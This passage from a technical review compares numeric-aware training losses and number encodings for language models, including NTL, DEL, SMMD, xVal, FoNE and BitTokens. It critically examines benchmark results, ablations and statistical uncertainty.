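| Model | Up to five digits: cross-entropy | With NTL | Reduction | A six-digit factor: cross-entropy | With NTL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
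| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.49 | 11% | 1.11 | 1.00 | 10% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.43 | 0.42 | 2% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.39 | 0.37 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.43 | 0.40 | 7% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1% |
| Granite 3.2, 2B | 0.35 | 0.21 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Granite 3.1 MoE, 1B | 0.28 | 0.15 | 46% | 0.68 | 0.23 | 66% |

The Granite models improve a great deal, but the three larger GPT-2 models improve by at most 7%. Relative to the original error, only one of the six models improves more at lengths beyond those seen in training, although Zausinger and colleagues conclude that the benefit is more pronounced there.

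None of these figures measures how many products were exactly right. A product can be less than 1% off and still have every digit wrong, like the rounded answer to 347 × 862, so an average error of half a percent is possible even if very few products are exact.

The test closest to reasoning uses GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. T5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, solved 13.5% of them after training with cross-entropy and 17.7% after training with NTL. On 1,319 test problems, that is about 55 more correct answers, roughly three times the sampling error of the difference. However, each score comes from a single training run, and the doubt about the tokeniser applies here too. In an example printed by Zausinger and colleagues, both models correctly work out that a dinner party needs 24 eggs for one kind of soufflé and 30 for another. The cross-entropy model then gives the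 total as 62, while the NTL model gets 54. A better digit loss could plausibly correct this kind of slip.

With NTL, accuracy here rose from 15.0% to 19.4% on problems whose answer ends in 0, and from 20.0% to 28.6% on those whose answer ends in 9. One might expect NTL to do harm around round numbers, because a penalty on digit distance treats 199 as a bad answer when the right one is 200.

The gain is small compared with what better training data can achieve. Zausinger and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model that reached 81.5% on GSM8K after tailored fine-tuning.

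### Seven benchmarks, with and without distance

Zheng and colleagues compared several losses by fine-tuning five models on a large collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table gives mean accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Cross-entropy | NTL | DIST²Loss | DEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 45.2% | 47.4% | 47.6% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.8% | 53.8% | 53.1% | 55.4% |
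| Mistral-7B | 54.2% | 55.6% | 54.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.3% | 68.8% | 69.2% | 70.6% |

Averaged over the five models, NTL adds 1.1 points, DIST²Loss 0.9 and DEL 2.5. DEL, which ignores numerical distance, comes first every time.

An ablation on Qwen2.5-1.5B tests the effect of distance more directly. The model's mean accuracy was 52.9% with cross-entropy and 53.8% with NTL. DEL without its place-value weights reached 55.1%, and adding NTL's distance term lowered this to 54.3%. Place-value weights raised accuracy slightly with both losses, to 54.4% with NTL and 55.4% with DEL.

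Zheng and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and these differences are small. The seven test sets range from 220 questions (SAT) to 5,000 (MATH), and each counts equally towards the mean. Given these sizes, the sampling error of one model's mean is about 0.8 points, not counting variation between training runs. The drop from 55.1% to 54.3% is no larger than that, so the ablation is only weak evidence that distance does harm and no evidence that it helps. Some of the largest gains also come mostly from the small test sets. For CodeLlama, about 70% of DEL's improvement comes from AQuA and SAT, which have 474 questions in total.

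DEL's lead may also be somewhat inflated, because Zheng and colleagues seem to have tuned it on GSM8K, one of the benchmarks in the comparison. With the penalty switched off, the results used to choose DEL's settings start from 54.0%, exactly the model's score on the GSM8K test set.

On four of these benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH, SVAMP and SimulEq), the model wrote a short program and a computer ran it. The model reasoned in words only if the program failed. To solve the problem about Natalia's clips with a program, the model has to copy 48 correctly and choose to halve it and add the two numbers, but the computer works out 72. Better scores on these four sets therefore reflect better problem setup and number copying, not better mental arithmetic. The other three benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the final answer is a letter and a digit loss can only affect the steps before it. For Qwen2.5-1.5B,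 NTL added 1.5 points on average where the model wrote programs and 0.4 where it reasoned in words.

A loss can also raise accuracy without bringing answers closer to the correct values on average. On GSM8K, NTL raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 54.0% to 55.1%, but the average error of its answers on a log scale grew from 0.72 to 0.78. Errors in individual digits did shrink, for example from an average of 1.20 to 1.06 in the tens place. NTL penalises each digit separately, so it can reduce these errors without reducing the error of the whole number. DEL, which has no distance term, reduced the log-scale error to 0.63, presumably because the model got more answers right.

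Models trained with DEL still make calculation errors. In one of the failures Zheng and colleagues show, the model sets up a truck-rental problem correctly but then divides 74.75 by 0.25 and gets 303 instead of 299.

### Shuffling the number line

Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on GSM8K and, separately, on short arithmetic expressions from the DeepMind collection. The table gives exact-match accuracy.

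| Model | GSM8K: cross-entropy | NTL | SMMD | Arithmetic: cross-entropy | NTL | SMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 29.3% | 30.3% | 31.3% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.0% | 56.2% | 57.8% | 51.8% | 52.1% | 53.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.8% | 64.1% | 70.7% | 61.9% | 60.0% | 64.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 55.7% | 48.1% | 57.7% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 72.0% |

SMMD gains two to three points on every model, while NTL falls below cross-entropy on SmolLM3 and Llama3. The tokenisers probably explain NTL's failures. The Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a wrong token is at most 9 away from the right one. SmolLM3 and Llama3 have a token for every number up to 999, so the difference can reach 999. Zuo and colleagues chose NTL's weight of 2 in tests on Qwen models and then used it for every model. At that weight, the penalty can be about a hundred times as large with the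 larger tokens. Zausinger and colleagues recommend single-digit tokens for this reason. SMMD avoids the problem because its kernel levels off as distance grows.

To test whether SMMD works because it uses numerical distance, Zuo and colleagues repeated the training with the number tokens' values shuffled, so the loss kept its form but treated arbitrary numbers as neighbours. They used only the kernel part of the loss, on Qwen2.5 models. Two of the five tasks, reading the time from a clock and answering questions about charts, involve images.

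| Task | Cross-entropy | Shuffled values | True values | Share of the gain kept after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.0% | 56.2% | 57.2% | 55% |
| SVAMP | 68.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 51.8% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 28% |
| Clock times | 46.4% | 68.0% | 68.6% | 97% |
| Charts | 71.4% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 59% |

The true values did best on every task, which Zuo and colleagues take as evidence that real numerical proximity matters. But they beat the shuffled values by at most one point, again in single runs, and on four of the five tasks the shuffled version keeps more than half of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding any extra loss on the number tokens. Such a loss gives numbers more weight in training, and it compares the right number only with other numbers instead of the whole vocabulary. A simpler control would multiply the cross-entropy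 on number tokens by a constant, but none of these papers reports one.

Results for the other half of SMMD, its smoothness penalty, support the same conclusion. This penalty can favour a distant wrong digit over a neighbouring one, as in the worked example with 5 and 9. Used alone, it raised arithmetic accuracy by 2.0 points and clock reading by 28.8, compared with 0.5 and 22.2 for the kernel part, which does reward closeness.

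Zuo and colleagues also sorted the GSM8K answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B by type of error.

| Answer | Cross-entropy | SMMD |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 726 | 762 |
| Near miss (off by at most 1, or at most 1%) | 32 | 41 |
| Off by a power of ten | 16 | 10 |
| Off by 50% or more | 331 | 283 |
| Other | 214 | 223 |

With cross-entropy, only 32 of the 593 wrong answers were near misses, and correcting all 32 would raise accuracy by 2.4 points. More than half of the wrong answers were off by at least 50%, which usually means a step in the solution was wrong. A numeric-aware loss can still help with these if it prevents a wrong number in an intermediate step, because later steps use that number.

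Clock reading is the clearest case of predictions getting closer on average while fewer are exactly right. With Gaussian-smoothed labels, the average error of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images as well as text, fell from 87 to 55 minutes, but its exact accuracy also fell, from 46.4% to 38.4%. SMMD improved both, to an average error of 51 minutes and an exact accuracy of 74.3%.

### Ratings and household forecasts

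The case for distance-based losses is stronger when an estimate is useful in itself. In the rJokes task, a model predicts how funny readers found a joke. Zausinger and colleagues trained T5-Small on this task with NTL at weight 2 and measured the root-mean-square error, which penalises large errors most.

| Tokens | Loss | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 2.01 |
| Standard | With NTL-WAS | 1.97 |
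| Single digits | Cross-entropy | 2.02 |
| Single digits | With NTL-WAS | 1.81 |
| – | Separate numeric output, squared error | 1.82 |

Here, single-digit tokens alone had no effect, so the 10% reduction in error came from NTL. The reduction held over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. NTL also matched a version of T5 with a separate numeric output trained on squared error, the usual way to predict a quantity. NTL brought the predicted ratings closer to the correct ones, but the share that were exactly correct was 30% with or without it.

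In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict what American households will spend, earn or expect from their earlier survey answers. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on about 100,000 survey records, with and without NTL. The table shows the error on 18 numeric tasks divided by the error of a forecast that nothing will change, so a score below 1 beats that forecast.

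| Model and loss | One answer | Average of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, cross-entropy | 1.164 | 1.017 |
| Qwen3.5-4B with NTL | 1.117 | 1.008 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, cross-entropy | 1.101 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with NTL | 1.050 | 0.950 |

For a single answer, NTL lowers the error by 4% to 5%. Averaging 16 answers lowers it by more, and adding NTL then lowers it by less than a further 1%. The two gains probably overlap because both methods address sampled answers that fall far from the model's typical guess. NTL makes these answers rarer, and averaging reduces their effect. On tasks where the model had to give a probability distribution, more of NTL's benefit remained after averaging, at 4% to 5%.

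Each result also comes from only one random seed. Fine-tuning did not always help. Qwen3.6-27B scored 1.007 for a single answer before fine-tuning, better than either fine-tuned version.

### Regression by writing digits

NTL closed the gap to a numeric output on rJokes, but plain cross-entropy can sometimes match a numeric output too. *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) trained networks to predict quantities from tables of data. A large network processed the inputs, and a small transformer wrote the answer digit by digit. This model was trained with plain cross-entropy and compared with one that had a standard numeric output.

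On the real data sets, each with up to 10,000 training examples, the digit-writing version ranked the test cases better on most tasks. On synthetic functions with 5 to 20 inputs, the two versions were nearly equal. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, the rank correlation with five inputs was 89.6 for digits and 89.1 for the numeric output. With 20 inputs, it was 86.1 for digits and 86.8 for the numeric output.

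Writing digits works because a number's leading digits already say roughly where it lies. Suppose all answers are between 0 and 1 and the model writes them in binary. The first bit chooses between the lower and the upper half, the second halves that interval again, and after *k* bits the model has chosen one of 2ᵏ equal intervals. Song and Bahri prove that if the model can represent any distribution over these intervals and fits *N* examples as well as possible, the expected squared error of its estimated distribution is approximately

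(4⁻ᵏ/12) ∫ *f*′(*y*)² d*y* + 2ᵏ/*N*

where *f* is the true probability density. The first term shrinks as the intervals get finer. The second grows, because fewer examples fall into each interval. For a bell-shaped density and 16,384 examples, the best compromise is about five bits, or 32 intervals.

The formula treats the intervals as unrelated categories. With only 1,024 examples and more than nine bits, a model that chose directly among all the intervals matched the formula's prediction closely, but the digit-writing model did much better. Song and Bahri suggest that the digit-writing model tends to learn smooth distributions. If so, it treats neighbouring numbers as similar even though its loss does not. Saxena and colleagues' cross-entropy network treated neighbouring numbers in much the same way on modular sums.

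Song and Bahri did not test NTL or a similar distance penalty on the same model, so adding one might still have improved it. Their set-up is also more favourable than an ordinary language model's: every number is split into single digits, the model can output only valid numbers, and it answers without first reasoning in words.

With this method, when the format allows numbers of any size, the model occasionally writes a wrong exponent and produces an enormous outlier, which can ruin an average over several samples. Training the model to write the number several times and taking a majority vote on each digit reduced the problem. Chen and colleagues use reinforcement learning to score the whole number, with a reward of minus the squared error. In their 2025 experiments on tabular data and on predicting properties of computer code, this gave more precise predictions than penalties on single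 tokens. These are again regression tasks, scored by closeness, so the results do not show whether such a reward would produce more sums that are exactly right or better solutions to word problems.

### Small models and frontier models

The experiments with numeric-aware losses all fine-tune existing models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. None tests Zausinger and colleagues' proposal to use NTL in pretraining. The losses show little sign of damaging other abilities. NTL left T5's scores on a reading-comprehension task unchanged, and Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 61.3% on a broad knowledge test after fine-tuning with or without SMMD.

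Zheng and colleagues describe cross-entropy as the dominant loss for the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and none of these studies cites a training report from a frontier laboratory that uses a numeric-aware loss. This is only weak evidence that the laboratories don't use one, since they keep much of their training private. Their models have long been able to solve problems well beyond school level. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

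## Putting numerical structure into the input instead of the loss

A numeric-aware loss adds numerical structure when training scores a prediction, but the vectors that represent numbers can also provide it. Position coupling and Abacus embeddings do this by labelling digit columns. Switching to single-digit tokens also adds structure to the input, and it helped T5-Small more than NTL did. xVal, FoNE and BitTokens replace digit tokens with a formula that turns each number into one vector, so a number takes up one token however long it is.

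### How ordinary tokenisers cut numbers

*FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares how tokenisers split 12345.6789. Llama 2 uses ten tokens, one for each digit and one for the decimal point. GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 use five: 123, 45, the point, 678 and 9.

The second method groups digits from the left, which can misalign the columns. In 12,345 + 6,789, grouping from the left gives 123|45 and 678|9. The 123 counts hundreds while the 678 counts tens, so the network can't simply add the first tokens. Grouping from the right gives 12|345 and 6|789, which line up and can be added group by group with a carry. The experiments described below vary the size of the groups but not their direction, so they don't show how much the misalignment hurts performance.

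The number of digits per token strongly affects accuracy on multiplication. In small networks that Zhou and colleagues trained on three-digit multiplication, accuracy was 81.2% with single digits and 8.1% with a standard tokeniser that makes larger groups. On six-digit decimal addition, the accuracies were much closer, at 99.9% and 97.9%. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, found the same pattern in a larger network. One plausible reason is that single digits have only 100 products to learn, while two three-digit tokens can form a million pairs. However, single digits make sequences longer, which slows training. An epoch of the addition task took nearly 12 minutes with them and under 7 with the standard tokeniser.

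A comparison of frontier models shows no such advantage. Kreitner and colleagues asked several 2025 models to multiply without reasoning first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which splits numbers into single digits, got 13.6% of products right, and DeepSeek V3.1, which uses larger number tokens, got 20.2%. These models differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only weak evidence about tokenisers.

### xVal: a vector scaled by the value

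*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee et al., 2023) replaces every number in a text with the same number token and multiplies that token's learned vector by the number's value. If the numbers in a data set run up to 1,000 and the program rescales them to a maximum of 5, then 47 becomes 0.235 times the vector. To write a number, the model predicts the number token, and a separate output trained with squared error supplies the value. xVal therefore combines a numerical input with a numeric-aware loss.

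The whole network is then a continuous function from numbers to numbers, which makes it good at interpolation. Golkar and colleagues trained networks with 43.5 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits and had them predict the size of the first planet's orbit. For sizes missing from the training data, the mean squared error was 0.00016 with xVal and 0.004 with the best text encoding. With most of the text encodings, the networks never predicted a size that was missing from the training data. But for sizes in the training data, an encoding with three-digit tokens had less than a tenth of xVal's error.

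xVal is poor at producing exact values, even when no calculation is needed. In one test, the network only had to look up a number in a dictionary in its input, and it came close but couldn't reproduce the number exactly. xVal also has trouble when several answers are plausible, because it can output only one value. Golkar and colleagues suspect that this is why it did especially badly at estimating a planet's mass, and suggest predicting a mixture of bell curves instead.

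The other difficulty is range. Transformers rescale their internal vectors to a standard length, so if the number vector is already very long, doubling it hardly changes what the next layer receives. Inputs therefore have to stay between about −5 and 5. If a data set runs up to 100,000, scaling it to fit leaves neighbouring whole numbers only 0.00005 apart. A logarithmic scale fits more magnitudes in but loses precision. If the positive numbers from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ share an interval of length 5, each power of ten gets about 0.17, and an output error of 0.001 changes the number by more than 1%.

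Golkar and colleagues tried using several number vectors, each sensitive to a different order of magnitude:

the sum over *i* from −*k* to *k* of tanh(10ⁱ*x*) × (number vector *i*)

With *k* = 1, the input 0.235 has the coefficients 0.02, 0.23 and 0.98. The extra vectors barely improved temperature forecasts, and the error on unseen orbit sizes was almost five times as large with *k* = 1 as with a single vector. *Interleaving Text and Number Embeddings to Solve Mathemathics Problems* instead produces the number's vector with a small MLP, which removes the need to clip large values.

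### FoNE: a circle for each digit

FoNE, from the group that found waves in GPT-2-XL, builds those waves into the input from the start. It represents a number as a point on each of several circles, one per digit, with periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on (and 1, 0.1 and so on for decimals). The table shows the code for 47.

| Period | Fraction of a turn | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
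| 10 | 0.7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 169.2° | −0.98 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 16.9° | 0.96 | 0.29 |

The network outputs one pair of coordinates for each digit of the answer, and a program picks the digit from 0 to 9 whose point on the circle matches best. The input encoding is slightly different, because the position on the second circle depends on the ones digit as well as the tens digit. For 47, that position is nearer to the point for 5 (180°) than to the point for 4 (144°), so even copying a number takes a little computation.

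With circles based on 5 instead of 10, accuracy on decimal addition fell from 100% to 1.5%, since 2 and 7 then share a point. The circles also do better than a plain list of digits, such as 5, 6, 7 for 567. Rescaling these lists to a standard length makes those for 888,888 and 999,999 nearly the same. The plain list reached at best 99.3% accuracy after 100 epochs, and FoNE passed that in six.

On six-digit decimal addition, FoNE needed 64 times fewer training examples than digit or subword tokens to reach 99% accuracy. A 26.6-million-parameter network using FoNE reached 100%, outperforming a fine-tuned Llama 3.2. The abstract also gives 100% for multiplication, but the tables show 98.6% to just under 100% for three-digit factors.

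Ordinary floating-point numbers hold only about 15 digits, so FoNE has to split longer numbers into groups. An eight-layer network using groups of five digits averaged 97.4% accuracy on additions of up to 60 digits. FoNE can also supply the digit vectors for Abacus embeddings, which improved Abacus's results on sums longer than those in training.

### Why waves suit addition and not multiplication

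Adding two numbers adds their angles on every circle at once, as on a clock. For 47 + 86 = 133, the circle with period 100 ends at 0.33 of a turn and the one with period 1,000 at 0.133. No carry has to pass from one circle to the next, because the angle on each circle already includes the lower digits.

Multiplication has no such rule. To get 47 × 86 from the angle of 47, the network would have to multiply that angle by 86. On the circle with period 100, this gives the correct last two digits if the angle is exact, since 169.2° × 86 is 40 full turns plus 151.2°, or 0.42 of a turn, and the product is 4,042. But an error of 1° in the first angle grows to 86°, nearly a quarter of the circle. The network also needs 86 as a quantity, and its input gives only angles.

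Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network must therefore decode both numbers into digits, multiply and carry as on paper, and turn the result back into waves. They also try to prove that every wave of the product needs information from many waves of the factors. This claim is too strong for whole numbers, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, but it holds for the higher digits.

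They tried encoding the logarithm of each number instead. Multiplication then becomes addition of angles, as it does for residues ordered by exponent, but ordinary addition becomes hard. They also tried giving a network both encodings and having it select between them, but this did not work.

### BitTokens: the bits of the number

Kreitner and colleagues' own proposal uses the 64 bits in which computers usually store a number: one for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits after the binary point. In binary, 47 is 101111, or 1.01111 × 2⁵. The sign bit is 0, the exponent is stored as 1023 + 5 = 1028, and the remaining bits are 01111 followed by 47 zeros. Each bit becomes one entry of the vector, −1 if the bit is 0 and 1 if it is 1. The encoding also includes the bits of the reciprocal, 1/47.

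An extra output layer gives a probability for each bit of the answer, and any probability above one half counts as 1. The training loss is cross-entropy on each bit, which ignores numerical distance. If the right answer is 7 (0111), predicting 8 (1000) gets all four bits wrong, while predicting 3 (0011) gets only one wrong, even though 8 is closer to 7.

Bits suit multiplication better than waves because the network can read each one separately. The exponents add, the leading parts multiply, and the product of two bits is 1 only if both are 1. Division becomes multiplication by the reciprocal, which the input already contains. Without it, the score for division fell from 99.5% to 35.1%. (The score is roughly the share of 15 significant digits that are right before the first error.)

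### The codes compared

Kreitner and colleagues trained a 117-million-parameter network with each code on a mix of comparisons, arithmetic and web text. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in size. The table gives exact-match accuracy and the average number of tokens in a multiplication question and its answer.

| Code | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Sorting | Tokens per product |
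|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three digits | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% | 92.7% | 31.5 |
| Single digits | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% | 95.5% | 49.7 |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 8.3 |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% | 57.4% | 8.3 |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 99.8% | 7.9 |

FoNE does much worse here than in its own paper, even on addition. The numbers are longer and cover a far wider range, and one network has to learn every task.

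BitTokens' lead depends heavily on the order of the training examples. Kreitner and colleagues started with easy multiplications, those with few non-zero digits or bits, and moved to harder ones as the network improved. Without this curriculum, single digits came out ahead, as the multiplication score fell from 99.1% to 38.5% for BitTokens and from 89.3% to 48.4% for single digits. As with the sparse modular sums, the choice of examples can matter more than how the numbers are encoded. The comparison also fixes the number of training tokens, so a network with BitTokens can train on about six times as many products as one with single digits.

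The ranking reverses on tasks with several steps. When each network was trained on only one task, the score for finding the mean of a list was 97.6% with three-digit groups, 96.5% with single digits and 53.4% with BitTokens. A network that writes its answer in several tokens runs through its layers again for each token, whereas one that uses a single-token code must produce the whole answer in one pass. Every code scored below 50% on powers and standard deviations.

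All three single-token codes change both the input and how the model outputs its answer, and xVal also changes the type of loss. Their results therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from the input alone.

### Numbers inside ordinary text

A single-token code keeps a number's value but can lose how it was written. A price of 1.50 and a measurement of 1.5 get the same bits, and a telephone number should not be encoded as a quantity. Kreitner and colleagues leave open how a production model would recognise numbers in different notations and choose how many digits to print. Zhou and colleagues expect the later layers of a large model to handle meanings such as a number's use as a year, but did not test this.

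One way around the problem is to keep the usual tokens and add the numerical code to their vectors. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) does this in one of its two designs, where the code combines waves like FoNE's with a term for the number's order of magnitude and another for its sign. The other design replaces the number's tokens, as FoNE does.

Kreitner and colleagues conclude that BitTokens do not harm language ability, because the network using them predicted web text better than the networks with other codes. But adding arithmetic to the training made that network worse at predicting text, at least at this size. Its perplexity (lower is better) was 28.3 after training on text alone and 48.8 after training on text and arithmetic together. Presumably, much of the difference arose because the network saw less text within the same budget.

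### Written steps, tools and large-scale pretraining

Large models can already do most of this arithmetic if they write out enough steps. On multiplication problems from the same test set, GPT-5 got 14.2% right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning, matching the small network with BitTokens. It used about 8,700 tokens per problem, while the small network's answer takes two. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out that they did.

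They call tools and long reasoning "crutches" because both add delay and neither lets a model calculate within a single pass. This is a good objection when a model must process large tables of numbers. It is weaker for an occasional long multiplication, where a calculator is exact and takes little compute, and it does not apply to word problems in which the model chooses the wrong operation.

None of these codes is supported by evidence from large-scale pretraining. Kreitner and colleagues trained their networks on at most 10 billion tokens, and Zhou and colleagues leave combining FoNE with pretrained language models to future work. Ordinary pretraining also produces some of the same structure. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) finds that different model families develop nearly interchangeable wave codes for numbers, and that strengthening the waves can reduce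 arithmetic errors. Zhou and colleagues also found in 2024 that giving GPT-2 small pretrained embeddings was enough to fix its poor performance on addition. A built-in wave code may therefore help most where training data are scarce, and add less to a model that has already learned such a code from text.
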